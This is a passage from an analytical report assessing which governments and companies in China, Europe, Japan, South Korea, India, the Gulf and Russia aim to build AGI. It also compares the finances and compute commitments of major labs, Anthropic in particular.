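Jamestown would reply that Beijing doesn't have to choose between useful AI and frontier research, because selling useful AI brings in money and political support that can help sustain the research. Efficiency is especially weak evidence of indifference to AGI, since Liang said DeepSeek needed efficient designs because its goal was AGI.

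Brookings could answer that if robotaxis and factory software count as steps towards AGI, no AI policy could count as evidence against Jamestown's theory. More useful evidence comes from decisions in which pursuing AGI would conflict with another government goal.

### Chips, money and orders

Chan suggests three such decisions. A government racing to AGI would import as many of Nvidia's best chips as it could, pool the country's computing power, and stop its companies from giving their models away. When he wrote in February 2026, Beijing was doing none of these. After the US relaxed its controls on Nvidia's advanced H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. It had not taken over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres, and it was promoting open models.

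The five-year plan includes a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina collection that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, notes that the planners also want to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters. Such clusters would be useful for training an AGI, but also for many other purposes.

Chan's tests are good at detecting a rush to build AGI but could miss a slower effort. A government that expected AGI to take 15 years might well build up its own chip industry first, so that no foreign supplier could cut it off halfway. China's limits on Nvidia imports are therefore evidence that it isn't rushing to build AGI, but they don't rule out that it is working towards it more slowly.

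Beijing spends heavily on AI, but it is hard to say how much of the money is for AGI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that this comes to $28 billion a year and also covers robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, while planned spending on Stargate, an American data-centre project, was $100 billion a year for computing power alone. An earlier national "megaproject" for AI spent only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. State banks also dislike risk, so they are unlikely to fund speculative research. ChinaTalk was writing in early 2025, before state investors bought their small stake in DeepSeek.

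The third premise, that the state has organised companies to reach AGI, is the weakest. Jamestown describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina collection, describes a looser arrangement. The finance ministry has proposed treating Chinese products as 20% cheaper when officials compare bids for government contracts. Subsidies reportedly halve the power costs of some data centres that use Chinese chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips because, in practice, it had to in order to win large public contracts.

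These incentives push companies towards Chinese hardware, whatever they build with it. Sun writes that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models". Ben Murphy of CSET adds that the planners want to give leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes in state-funded projects. A company could use that freedom, and some public money, to pursue AGI or to build better software for banks.

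### Institutes founded to study general intelligence

The best evidence that part of the Chinese state is aiming at AGI is that it helped to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with the backing of the city government and two national ministries. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, became known for his work on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles.

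Zhu thinks large language models are a dead end. In Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, he compares China's progress with them to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. His alternative has three requirements:

- **Unlimited tasks.** The system has to handle tasks that nobody defined in advance.
- **Autonomy.** It has to set tasks for itself.
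- **Values.** What it wants has to guide what it explores and learns, where today's models are driven by data.

BIGAI's test of a general system covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as five kinds of values, from basic self-interest to the interests of a group. Zhu argues that built-in values would make a system safer, because people trust those who share their values. Hannas and colleagues think the idea also appeals to the party, which fears models it can't censor reliably and might prefer one that had absorbed official values from the start. But developers would still have to instill those values and check that they last, which is much the same problem that developers of language models face.

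BIGAI says it aims to build AGI, but like AMI Labs it would be a frontier lab only if its unusual method needed far less computing power than everyone else's. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports Zhu's view that most people use "AGI" as a term for raising funds.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city also supports, is less committed to one method. Its founder and former director, Huang Tiejun, names three paths to general AI: models trained on large amounts of data, robots that learn through trial and error, and emulating the brain. He expects language models to keep improving with scale, but thinks general AI will have to combine all three approaches. Tang Jie, who was a leading figure at the academy, also founded Zhipu, which is now at the frontier.

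Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the mainstream. According to Chan, it is one of several labs, formed by local governments, that do basic research, write industry standards and train researchers. It also releases its own open-weight language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, has proposed building a "specialised generalist" as a milestone on the way to AGI. Such a system would beat experts in at least one field while keeping broad abilities. Zhou treats AGI as the eventual goal, but much of the laboratory's work would be useful even to a government that cared only about applications.

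Hannas and colleagues see this variety as a deliberate strategy and a possible advantage for China. In their view, American companies have bet nearly everything on language models, and China will have alternatives ready if those models stall. They compare the strategy with China's early investment in solar panels. Their evidence comes from public statements by leading scientists and officials and from a search that found 78 research papers. They discarded 15 of the papers as off topic and picked out 24 as examples.

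This shows that prominent Chinese scientists doubt language models, but not how much money or computing power the alternatives get. Some of the 24 papers are about improving language models, including one on more efficient ways to adapt them, so they aren't evidence of a search for alternatives. The study dates from January 2025, and language models have since become much better at the mathematics and reasoning it lists among their weaknesses. The Chinese labs with the strongest claims to be near the frontier, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot, all build on language models.

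The study does help explain the wording of the five-year plan. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", and two years later the planners wrote of exploring "paths". Funding several small institutes is a cheap way to do that, and the government doesn't have to decide whether AGI is near.

### Whether there is a race

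A state could pursue AGI for decades without racing anyone. People who say that the US and China are in a race usually assume that the first to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine. It holds that recursive self-improvement will keep widening even a small lead, and that the leader will then use its AI to develop weapons that can disable every rival's defences, so nobody can catch up. Chan reports that such reasoning became a key rationale for American export controls on chips.

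There is little sign that China's leaders believe the dominance doctrine. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition", though a diplomat would say that whatever China's intentions were. Chan finds the same attitude among researchers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that once somebody proves that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. If he's right, China would lose little by coming second, whereas the dominance doctrine implies that it could lose everything.

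The Chinese government wants to lead in AI but hasn't made AGI its goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a two-sided race "misleading" and argues that only American companies are racing, though DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are also trying to build AGI. Chorzempa notes that China's five-year plan mentions "fierce international competition" and thinks the plan has a lot in common with Washington's AI strategy. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI.

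The public record doesn't rule out a secret state programme to build AGI. Chan doubts that one exists because, if it did, Beijing would probably have told executives to stop talking about AGI. That isn't very persuasive, since executives can talk about AGI without revealing anything about a government project, and their talk might even distract from it. A better reason for doubt is that a programme large enough to matter would need a great many chips, and China's companies, which are already short of them, would notice the loss.

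Xi praised open source in Shanghai in July, but Graylin and colleagues mention possible limits on foreign access to Chinese models. If Beijing goes ahead with them, one of Chan's three signs will change. Arcesati can't tell whether officials are worried about dangerous models or about foreigners taking Chinese know-how. A government racing to AGI would want such limits, but so would one that merely saw its companies' models as valuable.

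## Developers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf and Russia

No established developer outside the United States and China both says it is building AGI and has the means to do so, apart from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, has the most ambitious goal, but SoftBank mostly invests in AI that other companies build. The French company Mistral trains its own large models, but its chief executive says he doesn't believe in AGI. Two newly founded labs, Ineffable Intelligence in London and AMI Labs in Paris, aim to build AGI but have far less computing power than the leading labs.

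Most of the other developers, and the governments that support them, want something else, which they call sovereign AI.

| Developer | Wording of the goal | Who and when | Grade | Frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | "sovereign, open-weight AI" at the frontier | The company, September 2026 | Disclaimed | Yes, narrowly |
| Cohere (Canada) | AI for businesses, not AGI | Its founders, several times | Disclaimed | Doubtful |
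| H Company (France) | Full AGI | The company, May 2024 | Stated | No |
| SoftBank (Japan) | To be number one in the era of superintelligence | Masayoshi Son, June 2026 | Stated | No |
| Upstage (South Korea) | AGI for work | The company's description of itself | No aim shown | No |
| Soket AI (India) | Ethical AGI | The company's description of itself | Stated | No |
| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi) | A design for an AGI system | Eric Xing and colleagues, 2025 | Inferred | No |
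| Sber (Russia) | None | Nobody | Inferred, weakly | No |
| Sakana AI, LG, SK Telecom, Sarvam, TII, G42, Humain, Yandex | None | Nobody | No aim shown | No |

### What sovereign AI means

A country has sovereign AI when it controls the models it depends on, so that no foreign company or government can withdraw them, change them or read the data that people put into them. Mistral sells this to companies as well as governments. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its funding announcement of September 2026, divides control into four parts:

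- data that stays inside the organisation
- models that the organisation can control and customise
- private computing power with predictable availability
- finished systems that the organisation can control and audit

None of the four specifies how capable a model has to be. Estonia would have sovereign AI if it ran a small model on a government server to draft tax letters, but not if it rented an AGI from an American company.

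An incident in June 2026 made the idea more popular. According to Huxiu, a Chinese business site, Anthropic suspended access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days from 12 June because of the US government's security concerns. European banks, hospitals and government departments lost the best tools they had. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian writer Jo Caudron says more bluntly that Washington cut off European access.

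Efforts to build sovereign AI and AGI start to overlap when a government decides that it can't depend on anyone else's best model. The government then has to match that model, so if American labs build AGI, it will have to build AGI too. A country could therefore end up pursuing AGI without any official having named it as a goal.

### Mistral, whose chief executive doesn't believe in AGI

Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral in 2023. He told the New York Times in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI, according to Lifeboat's *Mistral CEO Says AI Companies Are Trying to Build God*. Fortune (2024) reported that he also called his rivals' fascination with AGI "very religious".

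This is a good complaint about how some people talk. It partly applies to Tang Jie's definition of AGI as the sum of all humanity's intelligence, but it applies much less to the ordinary definition, because someone who rejects every religion can still expect a computer to match people at most intellectual tasks.

Mensch and Yann LeCun both reject the term AGI, but only LeCun has described a machine that equals people as his company's goal. In January 2026 Mensch compared his work to an electrician's and said that Mistral's role was to "transform megawatts into intelligence", according to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026). The funding announcement doesn't mention AGI. That omission alone wouldn't show that Mistral disclaims the aim of building it, but Mensch runs the company and hasn't taken back what he said in 2024.

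His doubts about AGI also affect his view of safety. In September 2026 he called the American debate about AI safety a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said Mistral wouldn't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

Mistral's work is harder to distinguish from that of the AGI labs. It released a preview of its best model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and the model's parameters later that month. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres. Two days after the preview, Mensch told French radio that Mistral was a few months from catching up with the American giants. He said the model could work for hours at a time and that Mistral would get much better at mathematics in the coming months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants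 américains de l'IA* (2026).

If those giants are on course to build AGI, catching up with them would mean building it too. Mensch would presumably reject that premise and say they are only developing better software.

A few months looks optimistic. Deutscher's *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (2026) reports that Large 4 is well behind models such as GPT-6 Astra on the most popular coding tests, though it beats Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026), Large 4 can't rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and its biggest weakness is the cost of running it. Mistral said in October that Large 4 significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the United States or Europe, but that may no longer have been true after Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Mistral reports a DeepSWE score of 61.7% for Large 4, well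 below Ergo's, though the two companies may have used different versions of the test.

Mistral still qualifies as a frontier lab, partly because of its results and partly because of its funding. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leaders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Other investors include Nvidia, BlackRock's funds and the state of Luxembourg. Mistral is also a partner in a planned AI campus near Paris that will cost about €8.5 billion, along with Nvidia, the French state investment bank and the Emirati state fund MGX, according to Letters from Prometheus' *Mistral AI is Europe’s Last Chance*. Mistral markets itself as a source of European independence, but it depends on American chips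 and a good deal of foreign capital. However, none of these investors can switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded.

Mensch has commercial reasons for what he says about AGI. Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. A lab with a weaker model gains if customers care about control as well as intelligence. It would also be odd to promise customers full control of their AI while trying to build something that might escape everyone's control. Mensch may still be sincere, but he gives up about as little by disclaiming AGI as a company looking for investors does by promising it.

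### Whether Europe needs a frontier lab

Mensch argued in an essay of 15 October 2026, "Build or surrender", that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would be "a fundamental mistake". He pointed to the internet, where Europe built on other people's platforms and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model can set its price, restrict its uses and withdraw old versions. Mistral plans to increase its computing power sixfold within a year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

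Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took the other side in September, arguing that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing frontier technology itself. Yet the Commission has just invested in Mistral through its fund. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab unrealistic and thinks Europe's opportunity is in building applications on models it buys, according to KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026). Junestrand, whose company buys models, and Mensch, whose company sells them, are both arguing for their own businesses.

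The two sides disagree about prices, trade and the risk that a foreign government will turn a model off, and neither talks much about AGI. Mensch's best evidence is the suspension in June, which showed that access to a closed model can end suddenly.

The best evidence Mensch's opponents have is that open-weight models already provide much of what he is selling. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer halved its costs by switching to Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The models run on European servers, so nobody in China can read the customer's data or switch them off. Mensch's side replies that other people still decide whether the next version is released, how good it is and under what licence. This dependence would matter more if Beijing restricted foreign access to Chinese models, as it was reportedly considering in July.

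Some critics reject the choice altogether. Caudron wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful model and concentrate on the most useful ones. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the idea that Europe must have American frontier models and should concede almost anything to get them, including cheap energy and easy permits for American data centres.

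H Company, in Paris, said it was working towards "full AGI" when it raised $220 million in May 2024. Three of its five founders left within months, and it went on to develop agents that operate a computer for the user. It counts as a company that has stated the aim of building AGI, but it doesn't have the resources of a frontier lab.

Mistral's closest counterpart is Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses and governments. Its founders have said that they aren't chasing AGI. One of them, Nick Frosst, told the New York Times in 2025 that today's technology wasn't sufficient to get there. His objection is more useful than Mensch's because it is about the method, and evidence could prove it wrong. Cohere has preferred models small enough to run on a few chips, so its status as a frontier lab is doubtful.

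### SoftBank, and whether an investor can target AGI

Masayoshi Son has talked about superintelligence for years. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that he was born to bring it about, and described it as 10,000 times smarter than people. It isn't clear what that figure means, since there is no unit for measuring intelligence in this way.

At the 2026 meeting, on 24 June, Son said that SoftBank aimed to be number one in the world in the era of superintelligence. He wanted it to lead by a wide margin in AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots, according to RYT9's *ซีอีโอ SoftBank ตั้งเป้าเบอร์ 1 โลกด้าน ASI*, a Thai report that draws partly on the Kyodo news agency. Son, who is 68, asked shareholders for another 10 to 15 years in charge (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’*). He also said that calling AI a bubble was "blasphemy against AI"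 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*).

SoftBank pursues this goal mainly by buying into other companies. Japan Herald's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion* lists SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, data centre plans, and stakes in chip design and robotics companies. The OpenAI investment is by far the most important for AGI, and Son expected it to reach $64.6 billion by October 2026.

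SoftBank is arguably targeting AGI. Son, who runs the company, states the goal more plainly than most heads of labs do. Training frontier models takes enormous amounts of money, and SoftBank has supplied more than Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and all the Chinese start-ups have raised combined. It is also risking a large part of its own fortune on the result, which is better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement. Without investors like Son, several labs that aim to build AGI could not afford the chips they need.

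However, SoftBank could become number one in the era of superintelligence, as Son wants, without building superintelligence itself. It could own shares and data centres while OpenAI did the building. As a minority shareholder, SoftBank can't decide what OpenAI trains, and if OpenAI gave up on AGI, SoftBank would have money but no team able to continue the work.

Counting investors would also make the list of labs useless. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would each appear several times, and anyone who bought a share in Anthropic in November would count as targeting powerful AI. OpenAI's goal would be counted once for OpenAI and again for each of its backers. An investor can want AGI and bring it closer, but it makes more sense to reserve "trying to build it" for organisations that train models or direct those who do.

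SoftBank does train some models through its subsidiary SB Intuitions, which builds the Sarashina language models mainly to be good at Japanese. The largest has about 460 billion parameters, and none are near the frontier. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to put about 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) over five years into a new company that would train a domestic model with a trillion parameters. The company would involve SoftBank and the Tokyo developer Preferred Networks. This is a sovereign AI project, and Mistral's experience suggests that a trillion parameters no longer guarantees a place among the best models. But if Son controlled a well-staffed lab, his aim would count in the same way as those of other lab leaders.

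In October 2026 Son warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*). The warning suggests that he means superintelligence literally, not just as a word for a large market.

### Sakana AI

Sakana AI is a Tokyo start-up that presents itself largely as a developer of AI suited to Japan, though its research is more closely related to AGI than its stated goals are. David Ha, a former Google researcher, founded it in 2023 with Ren Ito, a former diplomat, and Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The company raised about $135 million in November 2025.

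Its best-known work is on automating AI research. In 2024 it released the AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. In 2025 it helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and keeps the useful ones to build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

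Sakana's agent rewrote itself, which resembles recursive self-improvement, but it ran on language models that other companies had trained, and those didn't change. For the whole system to improve itself, Sakana would need to train such models, and it has far too little money to do that. Without this limit, its choice of research might be enough to infer that it aims to build AGI, because few customers ask for an AI that rewrites itself.

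### South Korea

South Korea has the most carefully organised sovereign AI programme. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and the games company NC AI. It budgeted about 530 billion won ($380 million) to provide them with computing power, data and help with salaries. The ministry wanted the models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, and planned regular evaluations to eliminate teams until about two remained.

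This target rises as the world's best models improve, so if the best model became an AGI, a Korean model would have to come close to AGI to meet it. The budget is small for that goal, since Mistral raised roughly nine times as much in its September round and is still behind the American labs.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated NC AI for its overall score and Naver Cloud for using the image-processing component of Alibaba's Qwen with the parameters Alibaba had trained. Naver Cloud's elimination showed that the ministry cared where components came from, which would not have mattered in a programme aimed purely at AGI. LG's K-EXAONE, with 236 billion parameters, and SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion, were among the models that went through.

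Of the original five, Upstage comes closest to naming AGI as its goal. It has said it is building "AGI for work", which would free people from simple and repetitive tasks. Software that does this would still fall well short of AGI, and Upstage's main products read documents and answer questions about them. Upstage hasn't described a more ambitious system, so the phrase doesn't count as a stated aim to build AGI.

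The ministry has separately said it wants to fund long-term AGI research, with a proposed budget of about 1 trillion won. This would be public support for AGI research, like that in China's five-year plan, but the national model programme would still not be an AGI project.

### India

India's government set up the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, to fund computing power, data, training and start-ups as well as models. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build the country's first sovereign large language model, and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. Sarvam presented the two resulting models, the larger with 105 billion parameters, at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

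Sarvam aims to build AI that works for people across India, including those who would rather speak than type and whose languages American models handle badly. General intelligence is neither necessary for this goal nor sufficient, because a system that excels at physics could still misunderstand spoken Bhojpuri.

Soket AI, another start-up that the government selected, does describe itself as working towards ethical AGI. Its task under the programme is to build an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is more than 20 times that size, and Soket has no known source of money that would let it compete.

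India has had a debate similar to Europe's. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, said in 2024 that India should let Silicon Valley build the large models and concentrate on using them. The government has in effect decided to both build and use them, but it has spent far too little on building models for the programme to count as an attempt at AGI.

### The Gulf

Money is less of a problem in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, yet their developers have mostly moved away from the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre funded by Abu Dhabi's government, released Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion parameters and was then one of the largest and best open-weight models. The largest model in its Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters. An organisation trying to reach AGI would be unlikely to shrink its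 models while everyone else's were growing, unless it had found a better method. TII presents the smaller models as efficient and easy to run.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, is the best candidate in the region. In 2025, its president, Eric Xing, and several colleagues proposed a new kind of world model as a basis for an AGI system that could act in the physical world and plan at several levels of detail. The university's Institute of Foundation Models has since built a world model along these lines, as well as the K2 family of language models. K2 Think V2, from January 2026, has 70 billion parameters. The university's research and hiring suggest that it is working towards AGI, and Xing writes about AGI openly, but a design in a research paper doesn't commit the university to building the system. Its models are also too small to make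 it a frontier lab.

G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, has helped develop Arabic language models, but its largest projects are data centres, including one for OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the deal required G42 to stop using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*. In return for American chips and expertise, G42 gave the United States some influence over whom it could work with.

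Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain in May 2025 under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain develops the Arabic model ALLaM, builds data centres and invests in other labs. It invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI. MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

These funds are in the same position as SoftBank, except that they haven't stated Son's goal. Backing three rivals makes sense for an investor who wants a share of whatever the winner builds, or assured access to it, so it is only weak evidence of whether Abu Dhabi would build AGI itself.

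### Russia

Sber, a state-controlled Russian bank, has shown more interest in AGI than most developers of its size. Alexander Vedyakhin, one of its most senior executives, co-wrote a 2021 Russian-language book whose title translates as *Strong AI: On the Approaches to Superintelligence*. In the early 2020s, a Sber subsidiary that trained Russian language models had a team called "AGI NLP" (NLP stands for natural language processing). Russia's 2019 national AI strategy also lists universal, or strong, AI as a subject for basic research.

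A book, a team's name and a line in a government strategy are weak evidence that Sber aims to build AGI. However, the bank has kept training general models from scratch. In November 2025 it released GigaChat Ultra, an open-weight model with 702 billion parameters, although it could have adapted a Chinese model more cheaply. A wish to avoid depending on foreign suppliers is at least as likely a reason as AGI, especially for a bank under sanctions. The sanctions also stop Sber from legally buying the best chips, so it would struggle to become a frontier lab even if it wanted to.

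Yandex, Russia's largest search company, disclosed in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, an approach that South Korea's ministry would have disqualified. Yandex uses its models in its search engine and its voice assistant, Alice, and has given no sign that it is aiming for more general AI.

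## Money, chips and staff

The big American companies and Anthropic have much more money and computing power than the Chinese labs. ByteDance and Alibaba come closest, but ByteDance reportedly planned to invest about $23 billion in 2026, while Meta forecasts about $140 billion. The Chinese start-ups are much smaller still, although their models are only months behind.

The letters in the table show where each figure comes from. A means an outside accountant audited it, C means the company stated it without an audit, R means journalists reported it from unnamed or private sources, and E means outsiders estimated it. A dash means no public figure is recent or specific enough to use.

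| Company | Revenue | Profit or loss | Cash or new funding | Capital spending | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn, Q3 2026 (C) | Operating loss $0.6bn, net loss $23.3bn, Q3 2026 (C) | $146.6bn in September, then an $81bn listing (C) | $0.5bn, first half of 2026 (C) | $895bn of commitments, mostly for compute (C) | – |
| SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI segment) | $7.6bn, Q3 2026 (C) | All of SpaceX: net profit $4.4bn, Q3 2026 (C) | $75bn listing by SpaceX, June 2026 (C) | $16.4bn, Q3 2026 (C) | More than 220,000 Nvidia chips at one site, leased to Anthropic (C) | – |
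| Meta | $64.6bn, Q3 2026 (C) | Net profit $9.9bn, Q3 2026 (C) | – | $34.9bn, Q3 2026; $135–145bn forecast for 2026 (C) | 1.3 million chips planned for the end of 2025 (C) | 79,000, end of 2025 (C) |
| Microsoft | $81.3bn, Q4 2025 (C) | Net profit $38.5bn, Q4 2025 (C) | – | $37.5bn, Q4 2025 (C) | About 15,000 H100 chips for its model MAI-1-preview (C) | 228,000, June 2025 (C) |
| Amazon | $717bn, 2025 (A) | Net profit $78bn, 2025 (A) | – | About $200bn forecast for 2026 (C) | Nearly 500,000 of its own chips in a cluster for Anthropic, late 2025 (C) | About 1.6 million, end of 2025 (C) |
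| DeepSeek | – | – | About 155.5bn yuan ($23bn) in 2026 (R) | – | 2,048 H800 chips for its V3 model, 2024 (C) | – |
| Zhipu | 724m yuan ($100m), 2025 (A) | Net loss 4.7bn yuan ($0.7bn), 2025 (A) | HK$31.4bn ($4.0bn), July 2026 (C) | – | 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations for GLM-5 (E) | About 880, June 2025 (C) |
| Moonshot AI | – | – | More than 10bn yuan ($1.4bn) in hand, end of 2025 (R) | – | 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 (E) | About 300, early 2026 (R) |
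| MiniMax | $79m, 2025 (A) | Net loss $1.9bn, 2025 (A) | HK$4.8bn ($0.6bn) listing, January 2026 (C) | – | 512 H800 chips for one stage of its M1 model, 2025 (C) | 385, September 2025 (C) |
| Alibaba | 996bn yuan ($137bn), year to March 2025 (A) | Net profit 126bn yuan ($17bn), same year (A) | – | 380bn yuan ($53bn) planned over three years (C) | More than 20 gigawatts planned by 2032 (C) | About 124,000, March 2025 (C) |
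| ByteDance | About $186bn, 2025 (R) | Net profit about $50bn, 2025 (R) | – | 160bn yuan ($23bn) planned for 2026 (R) | – | About 150,000 (C) |

Even the best figures here come mostly from the companies themselves, because accountants usually audit annual results, not quarterly ones. Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), but they are still fairly reliable because they appear in a prospectus.

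Figures reported in the press can be accurate too, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are. According to Mowshowitz, Bloomberg reported revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter before the company published its results. The revenue figure was within 1% of the one Anthropic later filed, but the actual margin was 15%.

The staff column is the least useful for comparing the companies. Most of Amazon's 1.6 million employees work in warehouses, and the company doesn't say how many train models, while nearly all of MiniMax's 385 employees were building or selling AI. The number of researchers training frontier models would come closest to a fair comparison, but none of the eleven companies publishes it regularly.

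### What Anthropic earns and what it has promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Usage rose, but price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

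The net loss of $23.3 billion is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are debts that turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year, when Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

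The operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of how the business is doing. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on building models and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This is good evidence that Anthropic aims to build AGI, because a company content with its current products would spend a larger share on running them, though even that company would need part of the research budget to keep up with competitors.

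Anthropic's capital spending is a very poor measure of its size because the company rents nearly everything. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half with $321.4 billion of leases that it had signed but that hadn't yet started. Ranking labs by capital spending would put Anthropic far below Meta, even though it is one of the largest buyers of compute in the world.

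The $895 billion of commitments is the better figure, but it needs taking apart:

- **Cloud contracts.** Anthropic has to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity idle. It pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.
- **SpaceX.** Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).
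- **Anthropic Direct.** This is the company's plan to have dedicated data centres of its own, which partners will build and manage. Its rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

These figures don't add up to the total, and deals worth "up to" a given amount may not count toward it in full. Totals from October also differ. Downing and Mowshowitz both put the compute commitments at about $800 billion, while Forlini gave $542–567 billion, including estimated payments of $125–150 billion for capacity that starts in 2028 or later. The November total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes. If Anthropic makes those payments, its commitments will exceed $1 trillion.

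*Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay about $70 billion within 12 months. The company can afford this. It had $146.6 billion in September, including an available credit line, and its November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in the listing, so it received about $79 billion before fees.

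Paying the rest is harder, because $895 billion is about 13 years of Anthropic's entire revenue at the third quarter's rate. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow several times larger, as it would if it believed it would soon have AI equivalent to a country of geniuses to rent out. Plenty of companies have overestimated their markets without believing anything so dramatic, but commitments this large suggest that Anthropic's belief is sincere.

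### Chips that appear in two companies' accounts

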